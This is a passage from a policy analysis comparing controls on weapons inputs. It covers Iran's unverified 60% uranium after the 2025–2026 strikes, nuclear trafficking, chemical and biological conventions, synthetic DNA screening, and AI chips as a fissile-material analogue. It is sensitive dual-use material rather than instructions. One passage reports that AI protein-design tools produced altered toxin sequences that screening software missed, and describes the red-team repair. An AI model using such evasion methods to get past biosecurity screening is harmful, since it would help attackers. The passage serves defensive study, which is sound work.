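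| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 11 | More than 3 years |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 1.6 | 10 months |

These yields are upper limits, because some of the uranium was below the top of its band. The first row is the most alarming, because somebody with that uranium and a very small plant would not need Natanz or Fordow. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that a bomb made directly from 60% uranium is technically possible but would be large and unwieldy, and thinks Iran would more likely enrich the material further first.

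### What inspectors lost

Israel attacked for twelve days, and on June 22 the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. The agency stopped inspections on the first day of Israel's attack and withdrew its staff by the end of the month, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025), but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. In November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full access, and Iran responded by canceling the Cairo agreement.

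The 60% uranium is most likely in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran stored at least part of it before the strikes. In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance, and asked to go in and measure the material. Inspectors can't tell from such images whether vehicles are moving uranium or clearing rubble. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked and that normal inspections were impossible.

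Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on February 26. Two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening attacks. Inspections stopped everywhere. Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026) reports that after three months of war, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of the nuclear program. This is weaker evidence about the bombing's effect than it seems, because the agency had seen almost nothing of the program except by satellite.

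### The June 2026 memorandum

In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. The public text is what American officials read to reporters, and CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) notes that Iran had not released its own version. In the text printed in AFP's *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal, which would settle what to do with the enriched uranium. The minimum was to "down-blend" it (mix it with less enriched uranium) in Iran under IAEA supervision.

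Down-blending would have made the uranium much harder to enrich to weapons grade. Diluting 440.9 kg from 60% to 5% takes about 5.7 tons of natural uranium, and enriching the result to weapons grade would take about twelve times as much work as enriching the 60% material. Until the final deal, however, Iran only had to keep its nuclear program as it was, and nobody outside Iran knew what state it was in. The paragraph on nuclear material set no date for inspectors to return.

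The memorandum lasted barely three weeks. American forces struck Iran on July 7 and 8, citing Iranian attacks on shipping, and Trump said the agreement "is over". Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026), from China's state news agency, reports 13 more nights of strikes that month. The 60-day deadline passed on August 17 without an extension. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) says the planned peace talks never took place, though the two sides had held high-level talks in Switzerland on June 22. On November 12, Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

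The IAEA sent its latest report to governments the next day. Reuters and the Associated Press both saw it and reported on it in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The account below draws on that report and the agency's fuller one from June.

| Subject | Last solid information | Position in November 2026 |
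|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 432.9 kg verified, 440.9 kg estimated, June 2025 | Amount, form and location unverified |
| Centrifuges | Inspectors lost access to the workshops in February 2021 | Number unknown |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it in June 2025 | Exact location and contents unknown |
| Bushehr power reactor | Regular inspections | Inspected September 12–15 |
| Undeclared material | Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 | No assurance possible |

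The agency aims to check HEU every month, but it had not seen this stock for 17 months. Inspectors have lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets them trust an old figure. They can't restore it just by returning. If they found 400 kg in the tunnels, they would have to work out whether the missing 40 kg was under rubble, in a damaged container or in use somewhere else.

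Iran says it will resume full safeguards once conditions allow, but not while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on November 19 that no technical obstacle remained and that Iran was "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Both accounts could be true, since Iran has an obvious reason to fear another attack and also gains bargaining power from the uncertainty.

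### Force as enforcement

The case for the strikes begins with Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, which grew under inspection from 274.8 kg in early February 2025 to 408.6 kg in mid-May. Iran was adding about 42 kg a month, enough for one significant quantity. At that pace, it would have had about 27 significant quantities by November 2026 instead of 10 or 11. The strikes also wrecked plants for turning uranium gas into metal, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. If Iran's government wanted a bomb, it would now have to replace some of these people and buildings without attracting attention.

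But the 27 would have been in places inspectors visited, and the ten are not. Before June 2025, inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had moved to take the material for weapons. Now they might not notice at all. Which situation is more dangerous depends mainly on whether Iran has a working enrichment plant that nobody has found. If it has none, the strikes gained time, and the loss of inspections is bearable. If it has even a small one, the strikes stopped the known production but left the most important part hidden. The obvious candidate is the Isfahan plant, whose location the agency doesn't know.

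The delay also has to be long enough to be useful. If Iran has the same 5% yearly chance of losing interest used earlier for weapons programs in general, a two-year delay gives about a one-in-ten chance that it does. Bombing could easily lower that chance. The 2025 and 2026 attacks both came while Iran was negotiating, the second two days after a meeting, which makes it harder to persuade Iran that giving up the uranium would keep it safe. Iran can also see that North Korea, which has the bomb, has not been attacked in this way.

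Other governments may also conclude that openness carries risks. A country under safeguards tells inspectors where its plants are, and Iran now suspects that this information helps its enemies choose targets. Nobody has shown that the agency's data were used to do so, but a similar worry helped defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946. In a June statement, Grossi called attacks on nuclear facilities "taboo", mainly because they could release radiation (IAEA, 2026).

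Earlier strikes offer evidence both for and against bombing nuclear sites. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq at Tuwaitha, before it started running. Supporters credit the raid with keeping Iraq from getting plutonium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources, that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined, secret one based on enrichment. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building, apparently with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have tried again. But Syria had one visible building and no known stock of fissile material, while Iran had several sites, trained engineers and hundreds of kilograms of material that could fit in a few trucks.

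Iraq in 1991 is the best example of force working, but the bombing alone was not enough. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors supervised the destruction of the equipment and shipped the HEU out of the country by early 1994. They could do this because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council was united. In Iran, by contrast, bombing has so far reduced inspectors' access.

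### Theft and trafficking

Thieves pose a different problem, because they don't run a factory that inspectors could find and aren't party to a treaty. Since 1995 the IAEA has kept a database of nuclear and radioactive material that has gone missing or been found where it shouldn't be. By the end of 2024, about 145 participating countries had reported 4,390 incidents going back to 1993. The great majority involved material such as lost medical sources and contaminated scrap metal. The agency linked 353 incidents to trafficking or malicious use. Only about a dozen of those involved HEU, and two or three more involved plutonium.

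Most of these cases involved only grams of material. The two largest were in 1994, when Russian police seized just under 3 kg of HEU in St. Petersburg and Czech police found 2.7 kg in a car in Prague. Three kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% is about a tenth of a significant quantity.

This is reassuring only up to a point, because the database includes only what police caught and governments chose to report. If police caught half of all such thefts, then about 14 others went undetected in addition to the 14 or so known cases. If they caught a fifth, about 56 did. There is no way to tell from the data which fraction is right. Some cases may also exaggerate the market. When 363 grams of plutonium were seized at Munich airport in 1994, the buyers were working for German intelligence and had offered a fortune, so it is unclear whether the smugglers would have found another buyer.

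The origin of the material is more worrying than the quantity. In nearly all the known cases, the owner had not noticed anything missing until police found it. A worker at a Russian plant took about 1.5 kg of HEU over several months in 1992, and police caught him by chance while pursuing somebody else. Small samples of HEU that police seized in Georgia and Moldova between 2003 and 2011 were similar enough that some investigators suspect they came from a single stolen stock, and no government has reported finding the rest. Accountancy has the same weakness here as at a large reprocessing plant. In 1965 American officials could not account for about 90 kg of HEU at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some suspected that Israel had taken it, others thought it had gone into the pipes, floors and waste, and investigators never settled which.

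Losing one part in ten thousand of the world's HEU would mean losing 124 kg, enough for four significant quantities at weapons grade and far too little to detect by comparing national totals. Better security helps, and so does keeping the material in fewer places. Since the early 1990s, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material has fallen from more than 50 to 22, largely because the United States and Russia took back research reactor fuel they had supplied. Most of what remains belongs to the militaries of nuclear-armed states, whose security outsiders can't inspect. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists got through the fences at the Tennessee complex where the United States stores HEU for weapons, and painted slogans on the storage building before a guard arrived.

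## Whether chemical and biological weapons have a controllable input

Guards can protect highly enriched uranium because nearly all of it sits in a limited number of known buildings. The ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are spread across factories, hospitals, farms and laboratory freezers. Seven questions help to compare them with fissile material:

1. Is the input necessary, so that every route to the weapon needs it?
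2. Is it scarce, so that only a few suppliers have it?
3. Can outsiders detect people making or moving it?
4. Can its owners count it well enough to notice a loss?
5. Can suppliers withhold it from a suspicious buyer?
6. Would a buyer who was refused need a long time to replace it?
7. Is its peaceful use small enough to supervise?

Necessity matters most, because perfect control of an input achieves little if an attacker can do without it.

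Fissile material meets most of the conditions for a controllable input. Every nuclear bomb needs it, few plants make it, and owners rarely transfer it without safeguards. A country that can't buy it usually needs years to build a plant. Its peaceful use is also manageable, since IAEA inspectors cover only about 1,300 facilities and other locations. Detection and counting are weaker, because small centrifuge plants are hard to find and the yearly material balances at large reprocessing plants are imprecise. If Kemp is right that most states can build simple centrifuges, fissile material also only partly meets the conditions of scarcity and slow replacement.

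### Chemical weapons

No single ingredient is common to all chemical weapons. Armies have used many different poisons, including some that industry sells by the ton. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, therefore defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. For example, it allows waterworks to treat water with chlorine but bans filling bombs with it.

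Inspectors can't see purposes, so the convention also lists chemicals that need routine attention, in three "schedules":

- Schedule 1 covers past weapons and their close relatives, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold one ton of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 covers other dangerous chemicals and precursors (ingredients for making weapons) that industry uses in modest amounts.
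- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, for products such as plastics and pesticides. Companies declare plants that make more than 30 tons a year, and inspectors can visit those that make more than 200.

Chlorine is not on any of the lists, although it was the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale, in 1915. The world uses tens of millions of tons a year, and no agency could track it all.

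Counting would not work well for bulk chemicals either. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tons a year and can measure its material to within 1%, as the IAEA expects of a plutonium reprocessing plant. By the same arithmetic as for plutonium, inspectors could reliably detect a loss from the plant's yearly balance only if it was about 330 tons or more. Syria's entire declared stockpile in 2013 was about 1,300 tons, or about four times that. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, doesn't attempt such balances. Its inspectors visit around 240 of several thousand industrial sites in a normal year and check that the equipment and records fit what the company declared. Any member can also demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has.

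This system can miss violations, as it did in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after nerve gas killed hundreds of civilians near Damascus, and gave up its declared stockpile. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used nerve gas in 2017, and chlorine as well.

The convention has still worked better than one would expect from its score on the seven questions. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tons of chemical agents that members had declared. Matched defense explains this success better than control of ingredients does, because it works fairly well for soldiers. Troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, and an army that uses gas has to wear the same clumsy equipment. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, about 1% of the military dead, so governments were giving up a weapon of limited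 use against a prepared enemy. Civilians rarely have masks, but a single gas attack on them still does far less harm than a nuclear explosion. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons that organisms produce, to cause disease. Material accountancy fails for organisms because they reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so somebody could grow a large culture from a trace of a laboratory's sample, and the laboratory's books would still balance. Growing the culture doesn't use up the original sample in the way that a bomb uses up its plutonium.

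Most dangerous microbes are not scarce, since they live outside laboratories in soil, animals or patients. The smallpox virus is the main exception. Doctors eradicated the disease in the 1970s, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus.

Biological weapons are also hard to detect. A vial of virus gives off no radiation, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Foreign governments learned the scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. American border agents can seize suspect biological material but still lack standard procedures to identify it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

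The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a system of checks until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Van der Kley (2026), in *Voluntary Weapons Control*, adds that biological weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield, so states had little interest in regulating the technology behind them. The ban does cover organisms built from scratch, because it applies whatever an agent's "origin or method of production", as Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*.

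### Synthetic DNA as a bottleneck

Building a virus from scratch requires DNA, which most laboratories buy. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as a computer file, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Biologists use this DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. When researchers first assembled a poliovirus this way in 2002, the work cost $300,000. The materials would now cost under $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

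Its authors and their research partners compared more than 200 points where someone could interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs it. A DNA order also gives some evidence of the buyer's intent, which the purchase of a pipette doesn't. The authors work for a group that funds DNA screening, so they have a stake in the answer, but Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues also call DNA synthesis a choke point in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

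The company screens an order with software that compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent guidelines broadly agree that sellers should verify every customer's identity and ask for evidence of a legitimate use when an order includes a sequence of concern.

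Checking customers is the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18, with similar or better accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the AI-assisted check would reduce the cost of checking a customer from 7–20% of the order's price to less than 2%.

How much of the market already screens orders is unclear. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen. Suppliers probably screen much more than 10% of orders, because the largest companies are among the 69 and others may screen without advertising it. About 200 of the suppliers make gene-length strands. A third of those are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so rules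 in these three places could cover most of them.

Companies that screen orders don't always do it well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory placed orders that should have prompted questions. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled the orders, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. IFP says that critics hotly disputed the method but unpublished studies support the general finding.

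IFP wants 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% of those to recognize dangerous ones. If a buyer chose a supplier at random, screening would then stop 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of first attempts and let 28% through. IFP argues that screening would also deter people who can't tell which companies do it, as hidden radio trackers deterred car thieves in some American cities. Car theft there fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had a tracker. But a car thief steals often and wants a profit, so a small risk of arrest each time adds up, while somebody planning mass murder may need to succeed only once and may not care about being caught. Reporting refused orders to the police therefore matters as much as refusing them.

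Software that looks for known sequences may also miss new ones. Wittmann and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer, giving them different sequences that might still work as before, and found that screening software could not reliably detect the results. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the company's researchers started the work in 2023 and kept the problem confidential while the software's makers prepared a repair. The repaired software flagged 97% of the altered sequences, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

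Defenders had a head start here, as they do when friendly researchers find a software flaw first. The danger may also have been smaller than it looked, because a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way didn't reliably keep working in laboratory tests. But the AI tools in the study date from about 2023, and newer ones may be better at preserving a protein's function.

IFP considers collections of live pathogens about as important to secure as DNA orders, because somebody who has a pathogen doesn't need to build one. Laboratories can also buy "benchtop" machines and print DNA themselves instead of ordering it. Few of these machines are in use so far, and IFP says that nobody in the world works full-time on securing them.

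### The rules in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House published a national screening policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with NIST-tested software, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must refuse any job that approved software hasn't cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

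It doesn't cover buyers without federal money, who do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. It also doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own, and NIST may not get enough money to do its part (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026). Closing the first gap would take a law. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate DNA synthesis security, but it has not passed.

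In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider rule, which would bind every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue and that adoption is likely in 2027. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since its science ministry, DSIT, published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). In August 2026 ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

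China has no national rule, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, which gives foreign companies, including those in China, a reason to meet American standards. As a large buyer, the United States has some of the influence over suppliers that nuclear exporters once had over reactor buyers.

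The table gives rough scores for the four inputs.

| Question | Fissile material | Scheduled chemicals | Stored pathogens | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Scarce? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Detectable? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Countable? | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Possible to withhold? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Slow to replace? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
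| Peaceful use small enough? | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Synthetic DNA scores "no" on counting because laboratories routinely copy it. It can be controlled only before the manufacturer ships it, whereas inspectors can check a stock of plutonium every month. It scores "partly" on peaceful use because software can check every order, although there are far too many for human inspectors to check.

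### Whether defense could keep up

Because control of materials is weak in biology, protection would have to rely more on defense. Biological defense has an advantage over missile defense because it can stop an epidemic without preventing every infection. A missile defense that stopped 60% of a hundred nuclear warheads would still let forty explode. But if each patient infects 2.5 others on average, any combination of measures that prevents more than 60% of those infections brings the average below one, and the outbreak shrinks.

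An attacker can prepare in secret, so the defenders start only when somebody notices the disease. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain was the first country to approve a fully tested vaccine, almost 11 months later, in December. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies, according to IFP. Several governments and vaccine makers now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

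Even 100 days may be too slow, because an outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week reaches about two million cases in that time. At that rate, there would be more cases than people after 11 months. Real outbreaks slow down because people stay at home and survivors become immune, but the lag explains why governments had to rely on lockdowns in 2020.

AI can shorten the first step. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that help detect pathogens, and others that bind to viruses and might treat infections. But design was already quick in 2020, when Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within days. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took most of the year, so AI would have to speed those up to change the outcome much.

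Early detection saves time more directly. At the same growth rate, finding an outbreak at 5,000 cases instead of 50,000 gains a little over three weeks. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers, without waiting for doctors to notice a strange illness. The warning helps only if someone acts on it, and acting on a false alarm could close a city unnecessarily.

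Air filters remove airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the germ, so they work without a warning. Tripling the flow of clean air in a well-mixed room cuts the amount of virus people breathe in to about a third. It helps less when people talk face to face, and it doesn't help against diseases that spread in other ways. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so fitting them with filters would take years and would have to be done before an attack. Stockpiled masks are cheaper and quicker to deploy, but they work only if people wear them.

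Matched spending could therefore protect against many outbreaks, but only if most of it came early, whereas societies tend to spend after a disaster. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, regards DNA screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

### Skill, materials and AI

Many people who worry about AI and weapons argue that AI matters most where skill is the main obstacle. An AI model can supply some missing expertise but not 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In the earlier example, only eight of the 8,000 people who would destroy a city had the skill. If AI gave the skill to one in ten, 800 would have it. If the weapon also needed fissile material, nearly all of the 800 would still be unable to build it.

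Aum Shinrikyo's history supports this view. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its several attempts to use biological weapons before the subway attack killed nobody. It could get the ingredients much more easily than the skills its scientists lacked.

The experimental evidence is mixed. IFP's authors helped to fund a trial in which 153 people with no biology experience spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The models gave no substantial help with completing the whole set of tasks, but people who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 7,000 trials. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the same people did all the tasks. It still suggests that the models helped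 a little with almost every task, but not enough for a novice to complete them all.

Newer models are much more capable, and the authors think this will probably be the last trial to find no substantial effect. Wormuth, a former US Army secretary, writes that AI already outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about difficult laboratory techniques. Answering questions is easier than getting an experiment to work, which depends partly on manual skill. But AI can also suggest from a photograph why an experiment failed, which is part of how supervisors teach that skill.

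Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program as a test, and that in under six hours it had listed 40,000 possible toxic molecules, including some known weapons. They made none of the molecules. Finding candidate molecules was never the main obstacle to making chemical weapons, but a long enough list makes the convention's schedules less useful, because inspectors can look only for chemicals that somebody has thought to include.

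The distinction between skill and materials is also less clear for nuclear weapons than it sounds. Kemp thinks a state's main difficulty with centrifuges is running a competent research program. If he is right, AI could help a government make its own fissile material, though the government would still need a factory and time. AI would help a terrorist group much less.

In biology, DNA screening does the opposite by adding a material obstacle to a weapon that people might otherwise make with skill alone. That may explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening in June 2026. They signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), an open letter organized in part by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The lobbying was unusual because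 the AI companies wanted Congress to regulate another industry's product, and the manufacturers who would bear the cost wanted it too.

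## AI chips compared with fissile material

The AI companies that asked Congress to regulate synthetic DNA have their own bottleneck, specialized chips. Some researchers want governments to control these chips roughly as they control uranium and plutonium.

The fullest case for this comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once somebody has published them, and talent is hard to measure. Compute comes from physical machines, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why it is easier to control:

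- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy power supply.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and work out how many operations (single additions or multiplications) they can perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with one or a few companies dominating several of the steps.

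They also compare AI training with uranium enrichment but admit that the match is inexact. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, and a data center, which turns data into a trained model, corresponds to an enrichment plant. Nuclear safeguards cover both the plants and what they produce, while control of compute covers only the machines.

Chip production looks easier to control than centrifuge production. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. Kemp estimates that a small centrifuge plant might cost $20 million. The machines that print the finest patterns on chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

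### The four properties in late 2026

The largest training runs are detectable because of their scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts them at probably more than 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues give the speed and power use of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2023, and assume that it runs at 30% of its top speed. On those figures, 10²⁶ operations would take about 39,000 chips 100 days. The chips would draw 50 megawatts and use about 120 million kWh, more than 400 times the electricity that centrifuges need for one significant quantity of uranium. Newer chips need less electricity, but a plant on this scale is still hard to hide.

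Excludability is weaker in practice, because smugglers move chips across borders and foreign customers can rent them over the internet. Even so, most of the chips are in a few places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%.

Chips are whole objects, like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, so an inspector can count them easily and doesn't face the 1% measurement error of a plutonium plant. Determining what a given number of chips can do is harder. Epoch AI's *Publications*, a list of findings from a group that studies AI trends, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A regulator who measured only raw computing power would have missed much of the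 growth in capacity to run agents.

The AI chip supply chain is still extremely concentrated, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Design is less concentrated. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips as well as buying Nvidia's, but they too rely mainly on TSMC to make theirs. Demand still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November, so a seller who turns away a suspicious buyer can easily find another.

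### China's own chips

China is the country most likely to build a second supply chain. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), so it makes AI chips for Huawei with older ones. This works, but it is slower and wastes more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine had not yet produced a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028.

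The shortage is visible in Chinese companies' spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It attributes the gap to export controls and China's lag in making its own AI chips. It considers it unlikely that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, but makes no firm prediction beyond that.

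Export controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and once it has one, the controls lose most of their effect. Iran similarly stopped needing a smuggling network once it learned to make centrifuges. Two supply chains would still be much easier to supervise than twenty. The United States could then limit the world's AI chips only with China's agreement, much as Washington and Moscow both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

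### The case against the comparison

AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear model fails for AI on three grounds, the first being that AI is useful for almost everything, while nuclear technology has one dominant military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Sastry and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the rules need not touch ordinary computers. They estimate that AI chips for data centers were under 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But those few chips have many different uses. Inspectors can infer something about a uranium plant's purpose from its enrichment level, since no power station needs 90%, whereas the same training run might produce a model that helps to design both vaccines and viruses. Refusing to sell AI chips therefore sacrifices more benefits than refusing to sell centrifuges does, and governments will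 be less willing to refuse.

The second ground is that AI has no input as excludable as plutonium. The article argues that the dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia is temporary, that smugglers already get around the controls, and that better algorithms can substitute for chips. These points are all true to some extent, but they prove less than the article claims. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, enriched uranium isn't fully excludable either, and controlling it has still gained time. AI Frontiers grants that export controls give a country a period before its competitors catch up. The disagreement is therefore about how long that period lasts and whether it justifies the controls' drawbacks.

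The third ground is that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, while the value of AI rises by degrees. Even one crude weapon changes how every other government treats its owner, but a mediocre AI model has no such effect. This is right about AI in general, though particular abilities can arrive suddenly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models in April 2026 made some of the largest gains AISI has seen since 2023.

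It also matters whether an old model stays dangerous. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city center. A model that was good at finding software flaws in 2024 is much less of a threat to a company that has since used a better model to find and fix the same flaws. Against such threats, defenders mainly need to stay ahead, and controlling the newest chips can help even while older abilities spread. A model that could guide a novice through making a deadly virus would stay useful to an attacker until people had a vaccine or some other protection. In that case the model's absolute level of ability matters, and a lead helps only if somebody uses it to build that protection.

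AI Frontiers would rather copy bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. But the nuclear comparison may still be useful to people who agree. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many don't depend on a close match. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. Others take warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, whose fate suggests that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Others use the radical proposals of 1946 to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously before.

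Hatz's point is reasonable, but the sample favors it. The review included only works that engaged with nuclear history to advise on AI, so it left out many people who had considered the comparison and found it useless. It also records how authors used the analogy, not whether their advice was good. For policy, the particular differences matter more than the overall resemblance, and three of them are large.

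### No radiation

Inspectors can tell from a grain of uranium dust how highly it was enriched, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. Sastry and colleagues point out that much of nuclear inspection depends on radiation, and that chips are harder to detect at borders because they emit none. Border detectors can easily miss highly enriched uranium too, so the bigger problem is inside the building, where inspectors can't swipe a surface to find out what the chips were used for.

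Outsiders would have to detect AI data centers by their electricity use and heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that large sites already meter their power and that infrared cameras can pick up the heat of an undeclared data center. Neither method can distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Outsiders can therefore find a large data center fairly reliably, but they need the owner's records or a device attached to the chips to learn what it is doing.

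### Copies of a trained model

Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A fast office internet connection could send them in a little over two hours. Stolen weights contain the result of all the computing that went into them, whereas a country that steals a bomb blueprint still has to get the plutonium. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards.

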